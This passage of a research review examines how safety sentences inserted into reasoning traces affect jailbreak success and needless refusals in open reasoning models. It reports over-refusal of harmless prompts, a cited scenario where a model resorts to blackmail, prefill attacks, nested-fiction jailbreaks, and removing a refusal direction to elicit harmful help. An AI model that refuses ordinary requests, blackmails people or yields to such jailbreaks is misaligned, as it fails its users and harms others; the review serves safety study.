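The primer lowered the attack success rate and raised the over-refusal rate in every model. Relative to the original rate, harmful compliance fell by 57% in Olmo, about as much as in the larger R1 distillations. It fell by 33% in Phi-4, 22% in Qwen3 and 15% in GPT-OSS.

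The last column gives a rough ratio of the drop in harmful compliance to the rise in needless refusals. For Qwen3, needless refusals rose one point for every 2.5-point drop in harmful compliance, while for Phi-4 they rose two points for every one-point drop. The ratio for GPT-OSS is very uncertain because both changes are small. If the runs were independent, each change would have a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points, and any ratio from 0.4 to 3.3 would fit the data.

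The two effects are equal in number when harmful requests make up 29% of all requests for Qwen3, 41% for Olmo, 49% for GPT-OSS and 68% for Phi-4. These figures assume that an operator's traffic resembles the test prompts, which it rarely does.

Both error rates are higher than an operator would normally see. Without a primer, GPT-OSS refused 58.1% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but only 7.9% of those in XSTest, and Qwen3 refused 1.1% of those in XSTest. For harmful requests, the classifiers counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, and by this standard Qwen3-8B complied with 85.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Mao and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, and Llama-Guard classified 41.4% of the answers as harmful. The samples may differ, but many of the answers counted as successful attacks in the table above probably comply without doing much harm.

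### More refusals or better judgement?

Ri and colleagues conclude that the primer and similar methods mostly make models refuse everything more often. Their figures allow a finer check. In a simplified picture, a model assigns each request an apparent level of danger and refuses when that level passes a threshold. A primer could lower the threshold, which would increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. It could also help the model tell the two apart.

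Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study this sort of decision, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

measures how well the model distinguishes the two groups. A value of 0 means that it refuses both equally often, and a value of 1 corresponds, for example, to refusing 69% of harmful prompts and 31% of harmless ones. Moving the threshold leaves $d'$ unchanged, provided that apparent danger follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups.

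| Model | Harmful prompts refused, no primer | Harmful prompts refused, primer | $d'$, no primer | $d'$, primer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 31.8% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% | 69.3% | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% | 68.1% | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% | 77.5% | 0.76 | 0.79 |

In Qwen3 and Olmo, the primer lowered the threshold and somewhat improved the models' judgement. The rises in $d'$ are roughly three and five standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, although the assumption about bell curves may not hold exactly. In GPT-OSS, judgement hardly changed. The conclusion that the primer only trades one error for another therefore fits GPT-OSS well but slightly understates the primer's benefit in Qwen3 and Olmo.

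Phi-4 got worse with the primer. It refused 71.9% of the harmless prompts and 68.1% of the harmful ones, so a refusal no longer indicated that a request was dangerous. This is possible because the harmful prompts hide their purpose, while the harmless ones sound alarming. Harmful compliance fell by a third, so an operator who tested the primer only on harmful prompts would have seen an improvement and missed the refusals of harmless ones.

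### Turning thinking off in newer models

Ri and colleagues also compared the four models with and without thinking. For every prompt, they sampled 32 responses in each condition and recorded the majority outcome. The condition without thinking is in effect ZeroThink, since the model must answer before writing any of its trace.

Thinking left the majority outcome unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. In Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4, it mostly changed refusals into compliance, which made the models more helpful on harmless prompts and less safe on harmful ones. In GPT-OSS, it mostly changed compliance into refusals. No model improved on both harmless and harmful prompts. Counting small shifts within the 32 responses to each prompt, as well as changes of majority, weakened the result for Phi-4 but did not change the overall pattern.

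An operator who gave GPT-OSS-20B an empty thinking block would therefore make it less safe. An empty block would make the other three models safer, but if at most 30% of outcomes change, it can lower the majority-based attack success rate by at most 30 points, even if every change is a new refusal. By comparison, ZeroThink raised the share of safe responses to disguised requests by 40 points in the 7B R1 distillation.

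Two other studies of Qwen3 find a modest effect in the same direction. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched thinking on and off in four small Qwen3 models and had one of Anthropic's Claude models judge whether the final answers gave real help with a harmful request. Mao and colleagues switched thinking on and off in three larger Qwen3 models, using WildJailbreak and Llama-Guard.

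| Qwen3 model | Study | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Relative cut from switching it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1% | 52.8% | 11% |
| 1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7% | 40.8% | 22% |
| 4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4% | 18.9% | 13% |
| 8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3% | 20.0% | 9% |
| 8B | Mao and colleagues | 35.4% | 41.4% | 14% |
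| 14B | Mao and colleagues | 32.3% | 35.6% | 9% |
| 32B | Mao and colleagues | 30.9% | 41.5% | 26% |

Latif and colleagues found statistically significant differences in the three smallest models but not at 8B. Both studies kept the weights the same within each pair, so the difference must come from the thinking itself or from the change of mode that comes with it. The largest cut in the table is 26%, compared with close to 90% in the R1 distillations.

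Different prompts and judges could explain part of that gap. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running ZeroThink on an R1 distillation and a Qwen3 model of the same size. The table gives the share of answers that MD-Judge, a safety classifier, rated harmless.

| Prompts | R1 Qwen 14B, untouched | R1 Qwen 14B, ZeroThink | Qwen3-14B, untouched | Qwen3-14B, ZeroThink |
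| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful requests | 60.4% | 99.2% | 93.6% | 98.0% |
| Six jailbreak benchmarks, average | 21.9% | 58.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 31.3% | 92.1% | 43.4% | 47.3% |
| DeepInception | 13.1% | 100.0% | 19.0% | 8.3% |

ZeroThink helped both models on plain requests, though Qwen3 had little room to improve. Against jailbreaks, the two models started from almost the same average, but the R1 distillation gained 37 points and Qwen3 gained 4. The difference was largest on DeepInception, which places a harmful request inside nested fictional scenes. The R1 distillation went from nearly always failing to never failing, while Qwen3 became less safe.

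The likely reason is that the models learned to respond differently to an empty thinking block. The Qwen team trained Qwen3 to work with thinking on or off. When thinking is off, the chat template supplies an empty block and the model gives an ordinary helpful answer. ZeroThink therefore uses a format in which Qwen3 was extensively trained to comply. DeepSeek never gave the distillations such a mode, and they may instead have learned to associate an empty block with refusing.

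Qwen3-14B fails most jailbreaks with thinking on or off, so thinking cannot be the main source of its weakness. This result limits the proposal in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that the safety of reasoning models degrades only once they start to think. To test that proposal, the paper compared thinking on and off in three models, all R1 distillations.

### Why the models respond differently

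The R1 distillations are unusually vulnerable models on which to develop a safety method. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families under several kinds of attack. It ranked the R1 distillations among the three most vulnerable families and GPT-OSS among the three safest. It also found that the distillations were consistently less safe than the models DeepSeek had built them from. Primers may work in the distillations partly by restoring caution that distillation suppressed, and that part of the effect would not carry over to a model that never lost its caution.

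A model's attack success rate without a primer explains only some of the variation in how much the primer helps. GPT-OSS started with the lowest rate and improved the least. But Qwen3 started with the highest, and its rate fell by less than half as many points as Olmo's.

Safety training inside the trace is a better explanation for GPT-OSS. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to recall written safety policies and apply them while it thinks. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, the model begins its trace by describing the request and calls the content disallowed in the next sentence. A primer that proposes thinking about safety adds little to a trace that already begins this way. The same training would explain why the model becomes less safe when its thinking block is empty, since it learned to apply its policies while thinking. The small gains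 from the honest-assistant sentence in the safety-tuned STAR1-32B also support this explanation. Still, GPT-OSS also differs from the other three models in size, architecture and data, and no experiment has isolated the effect of its safety training.

Inherited habits may also make primers more effective on R1 distillations than on other models. R1 distillations often open a trace with some version of "I'm trying to figure out how", and such openings tend to lead to compliance. A primer replaces that opening. If a model's traces usually start by noting what the user wants, the primer replaces a less dangerous opening. This would explain a smaller effect outside the R1 family, but nobody has yet compared the openings that different families write and measured how much a primer gains by replacing them.

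GPT-OSS also uses a different template. It has no thinking tags and reasons in a separate "analysis" channel that starts with its own marker tokens. A sentence that fits naturally after a start tag may look more out of place in that channel. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the weak result, because the primer shifted both of the model's error rates by about three standard errors.

The prompts are the hardest factor to rule out. Jeung and colleagues tested their primer on R1 distillations with mostly undisguised requests, whereas four fifths of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts are jailbreaks. The choice of prompts changes how the families compare even without a primer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, which uses a DeepSeek model as judge, reports attack success rates on StrongREJECT of 26.4% for Qwen3-8B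 and between 51% and 66% for three R1 distillations. On WildJailbreak, the rates are much closer, at 51.2% for Qwen3-8B and between 54% and 64% for the distillations. A fair comparison would test the primer on both families with the same prompts, both plain and disguised. Wu and colleagues have nearly done this for ZeroThink, but the primer has so far been tested differently on the four newer models than on the R1 distillations.

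The nearest substitute is Kim and colleagues' adaptive reminder. On the same JailbreakBench requests, it raised safety scores in three R1 distillations and in two reasoning models that started out safer, QwQ-32B and AM-Thinking-v1. Safety text in the reasoning trace can therefore help models other than the R1 distillations on plain requests, though the reminder is longer and more explicit than the usual primer.

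None of these factors explains Phi-4-Reasoning well. Its attack success rate was moderate at the start, yet with the primer its needless refusals nearly doubled and it could no longer distinguish the two sets of prompts. For now, an operator cannot reliably predict from a model's description whether it will respond like Olmo or like Phi-4.

### Larger models, closed models and other languages

The four newer models have at most 20 billion parameters, and Jeung and colleagues tested the primer in models of up to 32 billion. No one seems to have published a test of a short safety primer in a very large open model, such as the full R1 or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently, but point to earlier findings that size alone does not make refusals robust. There is also little evidence on thinking in large models, and the mixed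 results for Qwen3 in *SafeRBench* conflict with the consistent pattern in the on/off comparisons above.

Customers of closed models usually cannot insert a primer, but some commercial services let them supply the first words of the visible response. In January 2026, Li and colleagues listed Claude, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek among these services and warned that attackers could use the feature to start a response with words of agreement. Such prefixes raised attack success rates by an average of 35 to 41 points across the open models in their study. The first words therefore influence many families of models, including recent ones, at least when an attacker chooses them. A few words about safety may not have an equally large effect in the other direction, and the small change in GPT-OSS-20B is a reason to doubt that they would.

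The primer experiments also used English benchmarks and an English primer. In another language, an operator would have to choose between a translated primer and an English one, which might make the model write the rest of its reasoning in English. The opening-sentence results give some reason to test both, because the two R1 distillations responded in opposite ways to nearly identical English sentences. A translation can easily change whether a sentence describes the request or starts on the task.

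## Why do the first words of the reasoning matter so much?

For most requests, a reasoning model already leans strongly towards refusing or complying when it begins to think, and its reasoning tends to continue in the direction it starts. A safety primer works mainly by changing that direction. There is much less evidence that it makes the model weigh requests more carefully.

### Two explanations for the primer

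Jeung and colleagues believe that their primer is a "soft signal" that activates a safety-aware path of reasoning and draws on the model's existing ability, which they call its "inherent safety potential". On this activation explanation, the model has learned which requests are dangerous but fails to use what it has learned, and the sentence about safety prompts it to reason about the danger.

Ri and colleagues argue that the first words matter because the model continues from them. They found that its thinking about safety looks more like completing a given opening than revising a decision. If so, an opening that urges caution pushes the model towards refusal whether or not the request is dangerous.

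Both explanations predict fewer harmful answers, so a lower ASR can't decide between them. They differ on other points:

| | Activation | Continuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | Few extra refusals, because the model examines each request | Many extra refusals |
| Reasoning after the primer | Affects the outcome | Mostly elaborates on a direction already set |
| Changes of mind within the trace | More of them, or more effective ones | Fewer |
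| Safety text late in the trace | Helps if the model still has room to reconsider | Helps little |

The activation explanation needs one adjustment, because models that comply with a harmful request often don't need reminding that it is harmful. The work on self-jailbreaking found that they had often said so in the trace. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a similar gap in a medical model by putting its internal states into words. The same safety concerns appeared for six unsafe clinical requests that the model answered and 14 that it refused, but an intention to refuse appeared only for the 14. Twenty requests is a small sample, but the result suggests that a primer, if it activates anything, activates the step from noticing danger to acting on it.

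### How much depends on the trace

If a model decided whether to refuse or comply before it began to reason, its decision wouldn't depend on which reasoning trace it wrote. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate traces, then five separate answers from each finished trace. A judge scored every answer on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale.

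Let $\mathbf{s}_{ij}$ be the scores of the answers to prompt $i$ that follow trace $j$, and $\mathbf{s}_i$ all the scores for prompt $i$ together. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, the comparison is between the average spread given only the prompt, $S_{\text{prompt}}$, and the average spread given the prompt and a particular trace, $S_{\text{trace}}$:

$$S_{\text{prompt}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\; \sigma[\mathbf{s}_i], \qquad S_{\text{trace}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{j}\; \sigma[\mathbf{s}_{ij}]$$

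Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer after one trace scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The scores don't vary within either trace, so $\sigma[\mathbf{s}_{i1}] = \sigma[\mathbf{s}_{i2}] = 0$. Across both traces, half the scores are 0 and half are 1, so $\sigma[\mathbf{s}_i] = 0.5$. All the variation comes from which trace the model wrote. If the trace made no difference, the standard deviation within each trace would be about equal to the standard deviation across both.

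| Model | Mean score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the prompt and trace | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this fall would appear even if the trace had no effect, because five answers are a small group. For example, a model might comply with a request one time in ten, whatever its trace contains. Five answers would then all be refusals 59% of the time, giving a spread of zero, while 25 answers would include at least one compliance 93% of the time. The average spread would be about 0.28 over 25 answers and 0.19 within groups of five, a fall of a third. So the 38% fall in Qwen3-8B is weak evidence by itself.

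The results for individual prompts are more convincing. When Yamaguchi and colleagues asked the 8B Llama distillation for a lesson in identity theft, all the answers that followed a given trace had the same score. The scores for the five traces were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. This pattern would be very unlikely if the trace had no effect on the answers' scores.

When a model is run repeatedly on the same prompt, its computation before the first reasoning token is identical each time. The runs can differ only because the software picks tokens at random. So if the model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies, the difference must come from the words it happened to write.

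### Where in the trace the outcome settles

A finished trace often ends with a statement of what the model will do, so keeping the whole trace nearly determines the answer. To find out which part matters, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only the start of a trace and had the model write the rest again. They began with the prompt alone, then kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. The model produced ten new completions from each starting point, and the spread of their scores indicated how much the outcome could still vary.

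In the 8B Llama distillation, the spread fell sharply near the start of the trace, in many cases after a single sentence, and then stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole trace. The Llama result led to the test of near-identical opening sentences.

Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts for each model, requiring a spread of at least 0.43 across traces and at most 0.03 within them. This guaranteed that the spread would start high and end near zero, so the finding is where in the trace it fell. Such prompts are also much rarer for GPT-OSS. Its average spread is only 0.045, so at most about 10% of its prompts can have a spread of 0.43 or more, compared with up to 49% for the 8B distillation.

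The difference between the two models is consistent with how each responds to a primer. If one early sentence can decide the outcome in a distillation, an operator who writes that sentence has a lot of control. In GPT-OSS, where no early sentence seems decisive, the same primer barely changed the results. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its function, but they add that the two models also differ in size, so training may not fully explain the difference.

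In other tasks, models also often settle on an answer or action before the end of the trace, though usually not this early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how each reasoning step changed the probability of the final answer. They often found one step after which the answer stayed fixed, and could shorten traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent's preferred action changed an average of six times before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace.

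An R1 distillation can also build up to an answer gradually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave the 14B Qwen distillation multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They then removed the hint and had the model answer the same questions starting from longer and longer portions of those reasoning traces. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose little by little as they included more sentences. So the first sentence's abrupt effect on refusal doesn't extend to everything these models do.

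### Reading the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested whether they could predict if a model's final answer would be a refusal before it had written any visible reasoning. They trained a probe, in this case a simple classifier called a logistic regression, on the model's activations (its hidden representation) for the first token in the thinking block. They always tested the probe on prompts it had not been trained on.

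The probe's success was measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen response that ended in refusal than to one that ended in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. The probe's yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliances.

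The first word itself was almost useless for this. A probe given only the word's identity had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 on harmful and harmless prompts combined, while the one given the hidden representation reached 0.90 to 0.97. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points along the user's request. These probes predicted poorly until near the end of the request, then improved sharply, so the model's leaning seems to form once it has read nearly all of the request.

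A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so researchers need to change the internal state to test whether it affects behaviour. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that, before the first reasoning token, a probe could sometimes predict whether a model would call an external tool. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite choice, the behaviour reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning.

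Yamaguchi and colleagues did something similar with refusal. They took the difference between a model's average activations in refusals and in compliances, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and removed that direction from every activation $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Harmful compliance rose in all four models. In one example, GPT-OSS normally refused a request about an illegal drug laboratory, calling it disallowed. After the change, it reasoned that the user might be a scientist and gave the requested help. Scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks also fell, typically by 5% to 30%, so the procedure damaged more than refusal. Even so, both experiments suggest that when a model's internal leaning changes, its reasoning tends to follow.

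### Answers from a partial trace

Ri and colleagues next asked how much the rest of the trace adds once its beginning is fixed. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then had the model answer eight times from each partial trace. If $q$ is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, the continuation variance is the average of

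$$4q(1-q)$$

over the partial traces. It is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were a coin toss, the expected value would be 0.875, slightly below 1 because eight tosses rarely split exactly in half.

The measured value was already below 0.2 at the 20% mark in every model, and it fell further after that. If one answer out of eight differs from the rest, the value is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \approx 0.44$, so an average below 0.2 means that all eight answers agreed for more than half of the partial traces.

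Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace, and that later thinking is largely rationalisation. Their measure supports this less directly than it seems to, because the model had to stop thinking and answer at each cut. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a paper on when to stop a model's reasoning, distinguishes the answer a model would give if stopped now from the answer it will reach if it continues. A model might refuse every time when stopped at 20%, yet comply after reasoning to the end. The continuation variance would be close to zero at both points despite this change.

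There is a limit to how often that can happen, because most requests had the same majority outcome whether the four models had thinking on or off. But there are still enough exceptions to matter for safety.

Low continuation variance also fits the idea that the opening of the trace decides the outcome. If the first few sentences decide the answer, continuations of the same partial trace will agree, even though a different opening would have led to a different answer. The sentence-by-sentence test showed this pattern in the 8B distillation, which is a reason to expect text placed first to have a strong effect. Ghosal and colleagues also found that steering a few early steps was usually enough to make a trace safe.

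### Changes of mind that change nothing

A model often appears to deliberate in its reasoning trace. It may write that a request seems dangerous, then that the user probably has a good reason, then that it should be careful after all. Ri and colleagues tested whether these shifts affect what the model does. They sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and three commercial models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. A switch between refusal and compliance counted as an oscillation.

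For each oscillation, they cut the trace just before and just after the change and sampled 100 answers from each cut. If $q_{\text{pre}}$ and $q_{\text{post}}$ are the two refusal rates, the effect is

$$\Delta q = s\,(q_{\text{post}} - q_{\text{pre}})$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a turn towards refusal and $-1$ for a turn towards compliance. A positive value means that the answers moved in the same direction as the text.

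Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of traces contained at least one oscillation. Most oscillations (71% to 92%) had no statistically significant effect on the answers, and about three quarters occurred when the refusal rate was already at most 5% or at least 95%. Of the significant ones, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so real changes in the model's decision do occur, but they are uncommon.

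These figures probably overstate how often oscillations have no effect. All three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a mislabelled sentence can make an oscillation appear where there was none. The test also misses small effects. With 100 answers at each cut, it can reliably detect only shifts of about 14 points or more near an even split, so a shift from 50% to 60% would not be significant.

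The primer's effect on these oscillations is the most direct evidence about whether it makes models deliberate. The table gives the average number per trace. An oscillation is "effective" if it significantly changed the answer.

| Model | Oscillations, no primer | Oscillations, primer | Effective, no primer | Effective, primer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
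| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

With the safety primer, both kinds of changes of mind became rarer in all four models. In Olmo, where the primer reduced harmful compliance the most, effective changes of mind fell by about 85%. If the primer led a model to weigh a request, both kinds should have become more common, especially the effective ones.

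Fewer oscillations could mean that a model identifies dangerous requests more accurately from the start and so has less need to reverse its decision. This explanation is more plausible for Qwen3, where needless refusals rose much less than in Olmo and Phi-4. It doesn't fit those two models well, because their needless refusals rose steeply.

### Openings that state a conclusion

The effect of the first words is clearest when they don't fit the request. Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 8B Llama distillation to begin its reasoning with "I think it's a harmful request" and another to begin with "I can't answer this question for safety reasons". They compared both with a copy trained to write the usual primer. When the first two copies began with their trained sentences on a harmless currency conversion problem, they stopped reasoning immediately and didn't solve it.

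| Sentence the model learned to write | BeaverTails harm score | Accuracy, MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (unmodified model) | 36.2 | 90.4% |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7 | 84.0% |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7 | 47.6% |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 2.0 | 75.8% |

These copies mostly accepted the claim that a mathematics problem was harmful because the claim was in their own trace. A model that examined each request on its merits would have rejected the claim and continued. Fine-tuning may also have had side effects, so this comparison isolates the claim's influence less well than one with prefilled text.

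The usual primer leaves the model more room to decide, since it raises a topic without giving a verdict. This favours the activation explanation, and Jeung and colleagues give it as the reason for their wording. But an open question may also push the model in the same direction as a verdict, only more weakly, which would explain why the primer preserves more accuracy and also lets more harmful answers through.

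### Safety text at the start and at the end

Jeung and colleagues compared their primer at the start of the reasoning with the sentence "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety" at the end. On StrongREJECT, the harm score was lower with the primer, by 30.4 points in the 7B Qwen distillation and 18.1 points in the 8B Llama distillation. With 60 prompts, these gaps are about 4 and 2.5 standard errors, respectively.

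Together with the earlier scores for the same models, the gaps imply that the closing sentence helped little. The 7B model would have scored about 45 with it, compared with 49.2 with no inserted text, and the 8B model about 28, compared with 37.3. If the only problem were that the models' reasoning left out safety, a reminder just before the answer should have helped much more.

The two sentences differ in wording, though, and "lastly" makes safety sound like an afterthought. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* avoided this problem by inserting the same honest-assistant sentence at the start, middle or end of the 32B Qwen distillation's trace. With the reminder prompt, the model refused about 70% of unsafe XSTest requests when the sentence came first and about 50% when it came later. It complied with about 96% of safe requests in the first case and about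 98% in the second. On SORRY-Bench, placing the sentence later lowered the refusal rate by 10 to 20 points.

So moving the sentence earlier increased refusals of both kinds of request. A general increase in refusals does not affect $d'$, which measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart. It is about 2.3 when the sentence is at the start and 2.1 when it comes later. The standard error of the difference is nearly 0.3, so these rounded figures are consistent with a general shift towards refusal and give no good evidence that the earlier position improves judgement.

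The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it runs. Macar and colleagues offer a related reason, based on a scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. They took reasoning traces that led to blackmail and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a pause. Handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, but sentences with the same meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

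Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions often clash with the text around them, and that the model ignores or soon overrides them. At the start of a trace there is no earlier reasoning to clash with, which may partly explain a primer's advantage. The clash may also explain why a handwritten reminder near the end has a weak effect, so that result doesn't prove that late thoughts in general have little influence. A concern that arose from the model's own reasoning might have more effect.

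### What the attention maps add

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* also looked for a mechanism in the model's attention. When a model processes a token, it draws on earlier tokens through sets of weights. The weights in each set add up to 1, and earlier tokens with larger weights contribute more. An attention map shows these weights for every pair of tokens.

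The researchers compared two maps for the Molotov cocktail question, one with the safety sentence after the question and one with it at the start of the reasoning trace. Later reasoning tokens gave little weight to the sentence in the prompt and considerably more to the sentence in the trace. More generally, the reasoning drew mainly on earlier reasoning. The researchers conclude that this is why a sentence inserted in the trace steers the model better than an instruction in the prompt.

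The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The maps cover one question and only the last of the model's several dozen layers. They also compare a brief refusal with a long explanation. In a short trace, attention is divided among few sentences, all of them recent, so each would tend to receive more weight even if it had no special influence.

A large attention weight also doesn't establish that a token changed the outcome. How much a token contributes depends on the information the model takes from it as well as on the weight, and information from the primer can reach the answer through the tokens in between. A stronger test would block attention to the inserted sentence partway through the trace and measure whether the model still refused. Even conclusive evidence that the model attends to its primer would fit both explanations, because the model has to read the sentence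 whether it reflects on it or just continues from it.

### Predictable outcomes that text can still change

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning trace influences whether a model refuses, while Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome can largely be predicted before the trace begins. Both can be true, because Ri's probe mostly measures differences between prompts, and Yamaguchi's variance comparison measures differences between runs of the same prompt.

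Suppose a model refuses each request in one half of a set 90% of the time, and each request in the other half 10% of the time. A probe that perfectly separated the two halves would have an AUROC of 0.90, in the middle of the measured range. One outcome in ten would still go against the prediction, depending on which tokens were randomly sampled.

Now suppose an operator adds a primer, and the refusal rate of the second half rises from 10% to 50%. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the end of the request is the same as before. A probe would find the same leaning there, even though the outcome often changes, because that leaning predicts what the model will do if nobody interferes. Something like this happened in Olmo, where the primer more than doubled refusals of harmful prompts.

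The studies seem to disagree more about GPT-OSS-20B. One found that the outcome settled gradually, and the other found little change after the first fifth of the trace. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled only prompts whose outcome varied from trace to trace, which are at most a tenth of that model's prompts, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over all prompts, including many that the model always treats the same way. The procedures differ too. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning from each cut, so their measure captures changes of direction that a forced answer would miss.

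### How to separate the explanations

The clearest test is whether a primer improves discrimination or only moves the threshold for refusal. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for the threshold, the criterion

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

with the same symbols as in the formula for $d'$. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions about when a model should act, describes $c$ as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two groups. A lower value means that the model refuses more readily. The activation explanation predicts a rise in $d'$, and the continuation explanation predicts a fall in $c$ with little change in $d'$.

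Applied to the refusal rates that Ri and colleagues report with and without the primer, the two measures change as follows:

| Model | Change in $d'$ | Change in $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.20 | −0.55 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.27 | −0.91 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | −0.47 | −0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.03 | −0.11 |

The threshold moved more than discrimination did in every model. Most of the primer's effect therefore fits the continuation explanation, but Qwen3 and Olmo also showed some improvement in judgement, which that explanation doesn't predict. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used the same two measures and found a similar result for instructions in the prompt.

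A control is needed to tell whether the small gains in $d'$ come from deliberation. An experimenter could replace the primer with a sentence that urges refusal without inviting thought, and adjust its strength until the model refused as many harmful prompts as it did with the primer. If the model then refused fewer harmless prompts with the primer than with the control, the invitation to think would have helped it tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from replacing the model's usual opening.

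Closing the thinking block right after the primer would also help distinguish the two explanations. If the activation explanation is right, the primer works through the reasoning that follows, so removing that reasoning should remove most of the benefit. If the continuation explanation is right, the primer alone might be enough. Qwen3 would suit this test better than the R1 distillations, which already refuse nearly everything harmful when the thinking block is empty. An empty block does little to protect Qwen3 against disguised requests.

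Finally, the sentence-by-sentence resampling could start from traces that begin with a primer, using prompts whose outcome still varies. If the primer leads to deliberation, the outcome should keep varying until the model has described and assessed the request, then settle differently for harmful and harmless prompts. If the outcome is already fixed by the end of the primer, the reasoning that follows does not determine it.

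## Do primers hold against jailbreaks, and do adaptive or trained versions do better?

A prefilled primer gives only partial protection against jailbreaks. It reduced successful attacks by 15% to 57% in four text models and by 28% on average in a group of models that also read images. *SAFEPATH* reports much larger reductions, but Jeung and colleagues had fine-tuned those models to write the primer themselves. Methods that insert a reminder only at certain moments also did very well in their developers' tests, but they did not clearly beat the fixed primer when Ri and colleagues tested both on the same prompts.

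### The prefilled primer under attack

Jeung and colleagues report that the trained version of their method blocks 83.3% of jailbreak attempts on the 8B Llama distillation. They tested the prefilled version on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, but not against the five jailbreak attacks used to measure that rate.

The evidence on the prefilled version comes from other groups. Ri and colleagues tested it on 2,500 harmful prompts, all of them adversarial, so the modest and uneven reductions they found were against jailbreaks. Ghosal and colleagues tested the primer on models that reason about images as well as text, using four sets of attacks, some of which hide the harmful request inside a picture. They drew three responses to each prompt and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the trace or answer of any of the three.

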